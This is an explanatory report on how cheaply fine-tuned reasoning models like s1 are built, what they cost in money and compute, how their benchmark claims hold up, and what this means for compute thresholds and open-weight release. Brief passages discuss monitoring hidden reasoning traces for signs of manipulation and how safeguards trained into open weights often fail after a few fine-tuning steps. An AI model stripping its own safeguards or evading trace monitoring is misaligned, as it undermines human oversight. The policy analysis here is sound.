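# Cheap fine-tuning for reasoning, and what it means for limits on AI capability

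## How a base model becomes a reasoning model, and who has to decide what

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers build one in stages. The first stage is very expensive and gives the model most of what it knows. The later stages are usually much cheaper and change how the model uses that knowledge. In early 2025, a group of researchers took a model that anyone could download and, with a final training run costing tens of dollars, turned it into one that rivalled an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. The policy implications depend heavily on how much the earlier stages had already contributed to that result.

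### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining is the expensive stage. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to better predict each next token. The penalty on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The only objective of training is to lower the average penalty over the whole collection.

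Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as in an exam paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the largest models, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the field measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

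### Post-training

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on many requests paired with good responses until it reliably answers instead of rambling. The technique is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to predict the example answers token by token, with the same penalty as in pretraining, but on text that somebody has chosen. Most people who fine-tune a model did not pretrain it. They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that another organisation has published. This starting model may be a bare base model or one that already follows instructions.

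In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against test cases.

Guo and colleagues describe how this went for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its base model with RL alone. At each step the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the working between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question:

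*advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Ignoring the formatting reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones, and nobody has to write a worked solution. But if all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

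After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for US high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. To repeat a run like that, another team needs the RL recipe: the algorithm, the rewards, the tasks and their order, the settings, and the computing infrastructure.

### What a reasoning trace looks like

Take a small problem. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?

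A model that answers directly might just write 47. That is wrong, and a reader can't tell from the answer what went wrong.

A reasoning model might write: "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. The 6 multiples of 15 appear in both lists, so take away 6, which leaves 47. Wait, that still counts each multiple of 15 once, and the question excludes them altogether. Take away another 6. The answer is 41."

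That working-out is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The example is invented, but real traces do contain "wait". Guo and colleagues print one in which R1-Zero stops in the middle of an algebra problem, writes "wait" three times and goes back to the start. They also found that the word suddenly became more frequent at one point in training. Real traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a reasoning model costs more to run per question than one that answers at once. Researchers don't yet know how faithfully a trace records the computation that led to the answer.

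Traces are also good training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For reasoning, this can be as simple as having the teacher solve many problems, saving the traces, and running SFT on them. The student's developer then gets much of the benefit of the teacher's RL without running any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. But it can spread an ability quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

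Developers also mix the two methods. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then SFT on roughly 800,000 samples, then RL again.

A short fine-tune that produces a big jump in test scores may have taught the model something new, or it may have brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Guo and colleagues lean towards elicitation for their own result, concluding that pretrained checkpoints already hold substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL unlock it. That is a developer's interpretation of its own experiment, and it may not hold for a fine-tune on another model's traces, where some of the ability could have come from the teacher model.

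### Open weights, and five months that changed the argument

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source", since the developer usually keeps the training data and pipeline private. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. OpenAI, for example, has since retired o1-preview from the interface through which outside developers used it, but DeepSeek could not withdraw the copies of R1 that other people have downloaded.

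On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports single-attempt scores on the 2024 AIME of 9.3% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1. The company credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not publish the method. It also withheld the raw traces and showed users a model-written summary. Developers still paid for the hidden tokens, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its weights, a technical report describing its RL, and six smaller models distilled from it. The licence allowed commercial use, and DeepSeek (2025) expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. The cheap model from the start of this section, s1, followed on 31 January.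 In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used SFT on 1,000 examples and published the model, data and code.

### Where a rule can attach

A government or company that wants to limit what AI models can do can apply the limit in four main places. Cheap fine-tuning as the last step of training gets around the limits in only some of them.

| Where the rule attaches | Examples | What a cheap last step does to it |
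|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A compute threshold; export controls on chips; a duty to filter training data | The fine-tune itself is far too small to notice. The base model underneath may still be covered. |
| Post-training | A duty to test again after further training; secrecy about RL recipes and traces | A testing duty covers the step on paper, but small private runs are hard to detect. Secrecy works only until someone publishes a substitute. |
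| Release of weights | A power to block publication; staged or vetted access | The rule can bind only before publication. The fine-tuning happens afterwards. |
| Use | Identity checks, filters and monitoring by the company that runs the model; laws against the harmful act | A private copy escapes the company's controls. The law still applies to the person. |

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. It rests on the idea that capable models need big training runs, which are hard to hide. Pretraining fits that description well, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute or data. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples takes far less compute and is much easier to hide.

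Governments can also try to limit AI capability by controlling chips. Shortly after R1 appeared, Ball (2025) argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that governments can restrict hardware but can't put the algorithms behind reasoning models under export control, because those algorithms are knowledge that other researchers will discover for themselves. He did not think R1 had made the US chip controls pointless. In his view, they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score, but they could restrict the computing power to serve AI to millions of people. A cheap fine-tune can therefore defeat a rule meant to keep an ability out of everyone's hands while leaving a rule about large-scale deployment mostly intact.

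Rules on release have come close to becoming law. Ball recounts that the ENFORCE Act, a US bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models, nearly made it into the annual defence bill in 2024. Developers can also restrain themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how the release of GLM-5.3, one of Z.AI's own models, went in steps: vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. (Z.AI is reporting on itself here.)

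Publishing a model's weights weakens controls on use the most. Identity checks, content filters and monitoring all require the developer to control access to the model, and Tse and colleagues accept that open release ends that control. But some protections don't depend on the model. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous sequence whichever model helped to design it.

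### The three decisions

Legislators and regulators have to decide whether compute-based rules still work. Pretraining a leading model is still very expensive, so a compute threshold identifies a small number of developers, and every cheap fine-tune starts from a model that one of them trained at large scale. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that distillation and training spread across many sites have made many projects less dependent on large central computing facilities. A threshold could keep identifying the big developers correctly while becoming a less reliable guide to which models are capable.

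Developers of reasoning models have to decide whether the benefits of withholding recipes and traces outweigh the drawbacks. OpenAI said it hid o1's raw traces partly for competitive advantage and partly because it wanted to monitor them for signs of manipulation. Monitoring meant not training the traces to follow company policy, and OpenAI did not want users to see text without that training. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. Outside researchers lose material they could study, and users lose a way to check the answer. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), a think-tank policy brief, describes an economic dilemma in which free copying between models spreads knowledge and lowers prices but can also weaken the incentive to pay for the original training. A developer also gains little from secrecy if a rival publishes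 something just as good.

The third decision, which developers and regulators share, is whether limits must be placed on the base model. A developer can keep the weights closed. It can also filter the pretraining data, removing material such as hazardous biology so that the base model never learns it. Or it can publish the weights with safeguards trained into them and hope that they hold. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning it withstands before it fails, and Tse and colleagues judge that current methods often fail after a few steps. They rate data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, but an incomplete one, because a user can still give the model the missing information.

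Limits on the base model sacrifice real benefits, because open weights let outsiders audit a model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it where data cannot leave the building. The value of these limits also depends on the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match the performance of an earlier closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. With a lag that short, a developer deciding whether to publish has to consider what other people could do with the weights after a cheap fine-tune, and an evaluator who tests only the released model will miss those capabilities.

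## Counting what a cheap reasoning model costs in money and compute

Press reports and blogs put the cost of s1 at about $6, about $20 or under $50. All three figures refer to the same 26 minutes of computing at the end of a longer project, which began with a model that someone else had spent millions of dollars training.

### How the researchers made s1

Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions, most of them from existing sets of mathematics and science problems. They sent the questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a Google reasoning model whose traces users could see at the time, and saved each trace and final answer.

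The researchers then discarded almost all of this data, starting with failed requests and badly formatted examples. Next they had two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempt the remaining questions, and dropped any that either model got right, since a model learns little from easy questions. One of the two was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, so every question left was one it had failed. Finally, they used a language model to sort the questions by subject, and picked 1,000 from across the subjects, favouring those with long reasoning traces.

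Anyone can download the result, and Willison did. He found mostly maths and science, with 15 cryptic crossword clues mixed in. (One asks for an investigators' facility in eight letters and four. The answer is "incident room".)

A Claude model graded the 1,000 traces and marked only 53.6% correct. The team kept the incorrect ones because it wanted examples of long, careful working more than it wanted right answers. This saved the money it would have cost to generate new attempts until every answer was right. It's also an early hint that the student model wasn't mainly learning mathematical facts from the traces.

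The training was ordinary SFT. It made five passes over the 1,000 examples and took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip of the period. That is 16 × 26 ÷ 60, or about 7 GPU-hours.

The s1 team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, but the model had already been trained to answer questions. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team had put the Qwen2.5 models through SFT on more than a million examples, including step-by-step mathematics solutions and 70,000 new logical-reasoning queries. Two more rounds of training followed. One used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other used the same group-comparison form of RL that DeepSeek later used for R1.

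The s1 team also used a technique called budget forcing when running the finished model. If the model tries to stop reasoning too early, the software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and can add the word "Wait". The model then continues and sometimes corrects a mistake. Budget forcing adds nothing to the cost of training, but it makes answers longer and so more expensive to produce.

### What the selection was worth

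To check whether the filtering helped, the researchers trained the same starting model on different selections of examples and tested each version on the 2024 AIME. The model scored 36.7% with 1,000 random examples, 50.0% with the chosen 1,000, and 53.3% with the whole pool of about 59,000. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen 1,000.

The AIME has 30 questions, so these scores correspond to 11, 15 and 16 correct answers. Training on the full pool took 56 times the compute of training on the chosen set and produced one more correct answer. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the researchers themselves say the full pool offers no substantial gain. The four-question gap between random and chosen examples is also weak evidence that choosing examples helps. Two other selections give it some support, since one picked only for diversity and one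 picked only for the longest traces also did much worse than the chosen set.

The result helps anyone on a small budget, but it complicates the accounting. Picking the best 1,000 examples by this method requires first producing and screening 59,000, so the saving in the final run comes partly from earlier work.

### Why the price was $6, $20 and $50

The $6 figure comes from the blogger Tim Kellogg, and Willison repeated it as the cost of 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The $20 figure comes from Niklas Muennighoff himself. Bailey (2025), in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model*, quotes TechCrunch's report that Muennighoff could rent the necessary compute for about that much. The $50 figure was a ceiling that several outlets put in their headlines, including SiliconANGLE in *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025). Muennighoff told Mauran,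 in *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*, that the cost was an estimate based on the running time and number of GPUs.

The $6, $20 and $50 figures are all for the same 6.9 GPU-hours of computing and differ only in the hourly price. Dividing each by 6.9 gives rates of about $0.87, $2.90 and $7.20 per GPU-hour.

The $6 figure looks too low. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) put the price of an L40S, a weaker chip than the H100, at about $1 an hour in *Tina*, a project on very small reasoning models. DeepSeek's published figures for R1 work out at roughly $2 an hour for the H800, a similar chip to the H100. A fair price for the final s1 run is between $14, at $2 an hour, and $20, at Muennighoff's implied rate.

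### A ledger in three columns

The price of the final training run doesn't include the cost of working out what to run, or of building the models that the researchers got for free. It helps to count these three costs separately.

| | Final run | Whole project | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 7 H100-hours | About 400 H100-hours for just three of the published training runs, plus the other comparisons and any failed runs | Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP; Google's training of Gemini, unpublished |
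| Data | 1,000 examples | 59,029 questions sent to Gemini; attempts by two Qwen models; grading by Claude | 18 trillion tokens of pretraining text; over a million SFT examples; public question sets |
| Staff | Someone to start the job | The research team's time, unpublished | Research teams at Alibaba and Google |
| Rough price | $14 to $20 | $800 to $1,200 for those three runs; the rest unknown | About $5 million for Qwen's pretraining compute alone |

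The 400 hours cover the final run, the run on the full pool and the run on random examples, assuming that the random-example run took about as long as the final one. That is nearly sixty times the advertised 7 hours, and it is a minimum, because researchers seldom publish the runs they discard. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language-model training, is an exception. Its reported language-modelling experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the variants and extra tests left out of the paper took about 7,000 more. Nothing shows that s1 had the same ratio, but readers who see only final results should expect that many other runs went unreported.

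Generating the traces cost the s1 team little or nothing in cash because Google was offering the experimental Gemini model for free, with a daily usage limit (Dataconomy, 2025). If the traces had averaged 4,000 tokens and Google had charged $1 per million tokens, the 59,029 traces would have cost about $240, more than ten times the cost of the final training run. *R2-Write* (2026), which trained models to reflect on and revise their own writing, reports actual costs for building its dataset. These include $81 for generating grading rubrics and $52 for a judge model, each more than the cost of s1's whole training run.

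People disagree about what the headline price means because of the inherited column. BGR's *This AI is as good as ChatGPT o1* (2025) called the cost misleading because s1 was distilled from a more advanced AI that somebody had to develop first. That's true, and the $20 would have bought very little without Qwen's weights and Gemini's traces.

But inherited costs are only a barrier if a newcomer has to pay them, and the weights are free to download. The s1 team lowered the cost further by publishing the 1,000 examples and the code. For the next person who wants this particular model, most of the costs in the middle column now belong in the inherited one, and making the model takes about $20 and an afternoon.

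So the right column depends on the question. A regulator asking who could reproduce s1 today should look at the final run. The whole project is a much better guide to who could do the same in a new field with no curated examples available, and it would still be within reach of a modest research group. The inherited column matters most for a developer deciding whether to release weights at all, because a release would add to what others can inherit.

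A later experiment shows how much the inherited column can change while the final run stays small. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on an updated version of s1's dataset, which still had 1,000 questions but used traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 64.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.0% for the one trained on the original dataset. The two teams' test set-ups may differ, so the comparison is rough. The better result cost the fine-tuned model's developers hardly any more, because DeepSeek had already paid to develop R1.

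Hwang and colleagues then removed the middle of the traces, about 20% of the tokens, and the score rose to 68.9%. The average across three benchmarks rose less, from 73.5% to 75.2%. The shortened dataset did at least as well as the full one, which suggests that the s1 recipe could have been even cheaper.

### Counting operations instead of dollars

Dollar prices move with the rental market, so researchers and regulators who want to compare training runs often count FLOP. For a standard language model there is a simple approximation:

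*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

For each token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 more per parameter.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the model's size as 32B and the pretraining data as 18 trillion tokens. The more exact parameter count usually quoted is 32.5 billion. Assuming that this model saw all 18 trillion tokens:

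*6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

Using the rounded 32 billion changes the answer by less than 2%.

For the fine-tune, one can start from the hardware. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Real runs never reach this, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of the maximum that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-organised run. The 6.9 GPU-hours are about 25,000 GPU-seconds, so:

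*25,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

The fine-tune used about 3 millionths as much compute as the pretraining. If the pretraining had taken 100 days, the fine-tune would have taken about 24 seconds on the same hardware.

The 40% is the least certain number in this calculation, because utilisation can vary a lot. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, called the utilisation in DeepSeek's training run unspectacular and said the model's design was the likely reason. DeepSeek's model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, most of which sit on different GPUs, so the chips have to communicate for almost every token. Qwen2.5-32B doesn't have that problem, but its fine-tuning run took only 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, so nobody needed to tune it for efficiency.

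Counting tokens gives a check that doesn't depend on utilisation. If the 1,000 examples average about 5,000 tokens and the model sees each one five times, it trains on 25 million tokens. The formula then gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is half the hardware estimate and would mean a utilisation of about 20%. Hwang and colleagues describe s1's context limit as 20,000 tokens, and if every example had been that long, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is an upper bound. So the fine-tune took between 1 and 6 millionths of the pretraining compute, and no change to these assumptions could bring it close to 1%.

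Counting more of the project makes little difference. The 400 known GPU-hours come to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40% utilisation, still less than 2 parts in 10,000. Even Alibaba's instruction tuning probably used far more compute than s1. The Qwen team trained on its million-plus examples twice. If the examples averaged only 1,000 tokens, that took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or forty times the s1 run.

The same arithmetic gives the $5 million in the ledger. At 40% utilisation, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2.5 million H100-hours, which cost $5 million at $2 an hour. Alibaba hasn't confirmed that figure. It covers only the final pretraining run, and the same kind of omission makes $20 a poor description of what s1 cost. The Qwen team also reports running scaling experiments on models from 44 million to 14 billion parameters and using larger, earlier Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, both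 of which added to the cost.

### How s1 compares with other cheap projects

s1 used SFT on another model's traces. Most other low-cost projects have used RL, which tends to need more computing because the model has to generate its own attempts. *R2-Write* gives both figures for one project: 40 GPU-hours for SFT and 580 for RL. For its 8-billion-parameter model, the RL stage raised the score on HelloBench, a test of open-ended writing, from 80.3 to 82.0.

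Training costs are hard to compare because projects report them differently. To compare them, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the total that DeepScaleR had reported, but calculated Open-RS3's cost by multiplying its GPU-hours by a rental rate. A third project had published no running times, so the paper estimated them from the training code. The paper's own cost figure includes generating the attempts, trying several settings and choosing the final checkpoint, which is more than most projects count.

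| Project | Stated cost | Starting point | Not in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues: s1 (SFT) | 7 H100-hours, about $20 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with Gemini's traces | Making and filtering the data; comparison runs; staff |
| Wang and colleagues: Tina (RL) | $9 for the best checkpoint, including its evaluation | A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | The other experiments, which bring the total to $526; distilling the starting model |
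| Open-RS3 (RL), cited in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | 96 A40-hours | The same distilled model | Distilling the starting model; earlier work on the questions it reused |
| DeepScaleR (RL), cited in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | 3,800 A100-hours, about $4,500 | The same distilled model | Distilling the starting model |
| *R2-Write* (SFT and RL, for writing) | 620 A100-hours, with data costs listed separately | Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters | Pretraining; staff |
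| *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) (RL) | 8 to 18 H100-hours per run | Models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters | Pretraining; any failed runs |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (RL and SFT) | About 147,000 GPU-hours, reported as $300,000 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining; trial runs on a smaller model; staff |

The GPU-hours in this table come from different chips, and 96 hours on an A40 provides much less compute than 96 hours on an H100.

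*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning* is the cheapest recent example. It trains a small model to summarise reasoning for a second model, the solver, whose weights stay fixed. With GPU time at $2 to $3 an hour, each run would cost between about $16 and $54. The paper's accounting is also unusually careful. The 18-hour total for its mathematics run is based on the 809 seconds per training step for which the GPUs were reserved, not just the 715 they spent on measured work, because someone renting them would pay for the idle time too. Like Tina, the paper covers only small models, so it gives little evidence of what it would cost to train a 32-billion-parameter model with RL.

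Tina shows how much a project's total cost can exceed its headline figure. Wang and colleagues kept costs down by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The headline $9 covers one run up to step 450, which produced the best checkpoint. They had to test the other checkpoints to find the best one, and training and testing all the checkpoints from that run cost $31. All the experiments in the paper cost $526, nearly sixty times the headline figure. To their credit, they report all of these figures, which few projects do. They took most of their training settings from earlier projects, whose teams had already paid for much of the trial and error.

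Tina's starting model matters even more. It scored 23.3% on the 2024 AIME before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the best Tina model reached 43.3%. The starting model was a small one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the $9 doesn't include the cost of training R1.

R1 is by far the most expensive entry, and the press has simplified its cost much as it did s1's. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000. That figure covers R1-Zero's RL run (512 GPUs for about 198 hours), R1's own training (the same 512 GPUs for about 80 hours) and 5,000 GPU-hours to create SFT data. It leaves out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. Even without pretraining, R1 took about 21,000 times as many GPU-hours as s1's final run. DeepSeek spent hundreds of thousands of dollars using RL to produce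 a strong reasoning model, whose traces can be copied for tens of dollars.

Evaluation can also take up a large share of a small budget, and can even cost more than training. In two of Tina's main experiments, training cost $15 and evaluation cost $17. Wang and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to run a single checkpoint through six benchmarks, and they had many checkpoints to test.

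## Judging whether the cheap model really competes

The claim that s1 rivals o1-preview comes from three tests. The answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is useless. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 70%. Muennighoff and colleagues give these scores, in per cent:

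| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1's starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distillation, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The R1 distillation is the same size as s1 and also started from a Qwen2.5 model, but DeepSeek trained it on 800 times as many examples.

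s1 beat o1-preview by 12 points on the AIME and 7.5 on MATH500, and lost by nearly 14 on the science questions. "Rivals o1-preview on competition mathematics" is a fair summary of that. "Outperforms o1-preview", as SiliconANGLE's headline had it, is not. The s1 paper's own abstract puts the lead at "up to 27%", which is a ratio (56.7 ÷ 44.6). In problems solved, the lead is less than four.

An evaluator should also look at the top row. Qwen was already within 1.5 points of o1-preview on MATH500 before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the near-parity on that test. Published scores for o1-preview also vary. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 81.4% on MATH500, which would put it behind Qwen even without fine-tuning. The s1 team tested s1, Qwen and Gemini themselves and copied the other scores from the developers' reports, so the rows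 don't all come from the same test set-up.

### How much thirty problems can show

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. If the 30 problems are a sample of all the problems the examiners might have set, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is:

*√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.567 × 0.433 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09*

That is 9 points. A 95% range for s1 runs from about 39% to 74%, which includes o1-preview and stretches almost exactly to o1. The same formula gives 3.5 points on GPQA and 1.1 on MATH500, because those tests are longer. Combining the errors of both models gives:

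| Test | s1 minus o1-preview | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +12.1 | 12.8 |
| MATH500 | +7.5 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | −13.7 | 4.7 |

The AIME lead, which got most of the attention, is smaller than its standard error. The science deficit is almost three times its standard error, and the MATH500 lead is almost four times. These standard errors are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Because both models faced the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would usually give a smaller error, but that would require o1-preview's individual answers.

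### One attempt or the average of many

The s1 team used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The model answers each question once, and its score of 56.7% is 17 correct out of 30. The alternative is to sample tokens according to their probabilities, let the model attempt each question many times, and average the results. o1-preview's 44.6% must be such an average, because 44.6% of 30 is about 13.4, which isn't a whole number of problems.

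Chance still affects the result under greedy decoding, which settles on one of many possible answers. A tiny change in the set-up can alter an early token and, with it, the rest of the working. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds, and report a spread of 5 to 15 points. Moving one model between computing clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, shifted scores by up to 15.

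They recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as the AIME, reported with a mean and a standard deviation. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck in the model's attempts, but only adding more problems can reduce the effect of which 30 problems the examiners happened to set.

Budget forcing also biases the reported score upward. In its tests on the 2024 AIME, s1 tried several lengths of reasoning and reported the highest score, 56.7%, so it chose the best setting on the same 30 problems it used to measure performance. An evaluator repeating the test should choose how many times to add "Wait" beforehand, using different problems.

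Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of just two problems. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) examined s1's published outputs and found that accuracy rose when the software added a fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Wu also cut other models' reasoning short at various lengths, and accuracy fell in every case, even in models that nobody had fine-tuned on long traces. The s1 paper's curve, which shows scores rising with more reasoning, therefore mostly reflects the effect of interrupting a model before it has finished, and is weak evidence that s1 had acquired o1's ability to use extra time well.

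### Whether the model had seen the problems

A model trained on the test problems may be reproducing memorized answers. The s1 team removed any training question that shared an 8-gram, a run of eight consecutive words, with a test question. This catches copies but can miss a translation, or the same problem with new names and numbers.

The filter also covers only the fine-tuning data. The 2024 AIME took place in late January and early February 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so worked solutions could have been in the pretraining text, though nothing here shows that they were. The simplest check is to use a newer exam, such as the 2025 AIME, which took place after the s1 team published its model.

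Hochlehnert and colleagues made that comparison for many small models, averaging ten runs each. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model related to s1, but not s1-32B itself. The s1 team had trained the smaller model on its updated dataset with R1's traces (s1.1). Each cell below gives the scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tune | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7 billion parameters (SFT) | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
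| LIMR, 7 billion parameters (RL) | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Open-RS3, 1.5 billion parameters (RL) | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters (RL) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |

The s1-style model improved at least as much on the new exam, which it couldn't have seen, as on the old one. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on 1,000 traces does more than help a model recall memorised answers. LIMR gained ten points on the old exam but nothing on the new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, and found the same pattern in several RL projects.

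A list of the cheapest reasoning models will include some that are cheap because their training did nothing measurable. In the bottom two rows, DeepScaleR, which cost much more to train than Open-RS3, kept its gain on both exams. Open-RS3's gain almost disappeared, although its developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points.

### What happened when others ran s1

Sun and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter s1 eight times on each 2024 AIME problem. Its average score was 35.8%, about 21 points below its published score and also lower than o1-preview's 44.6%.

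Sun and colleagues suggest that a single run may have inflated the original figure, but chance probably isn't the whole explanation. Their results by difficulty imply that one run of s1 should typically land within about 6 points of its average, and even the original score without budget forcing, 50.0%, is 14 points above that average. The set-ups also differed. The s1 team used greedy decoding, while Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and don't say whether they used budget forcing.

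The starting model's score fell by a similar amount. The s1 team measured it at 26.7%, Sun and colleagues at 14.6% and Wu at 13.3%. So fine-tuning added nearly the same amount in both tests, 23 points in the original (without budget forcing) and 21 in the re-run. There is solid evidence that 1,000 examples greatly improved the model, but not that they raised this particular model above o1-preview. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 did beat o1-preview's published score, averaging 56.3% in the same re-run. Because o1-preview has been retired, outside researchers can't settle the matter by running both models side by side.

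Sun and colleagues also sorted the 30 problems into four difficulty levels to see how hard a problem the small fine-tunes could solve. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Level (number of problems) | Starting model | s1 | s1.1 | R1 distillation | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 71.9 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium (10) | 13.8 | 58.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Hard (12) | 1.0 | 8.3 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 78.1 |
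| Extremely hard (4) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

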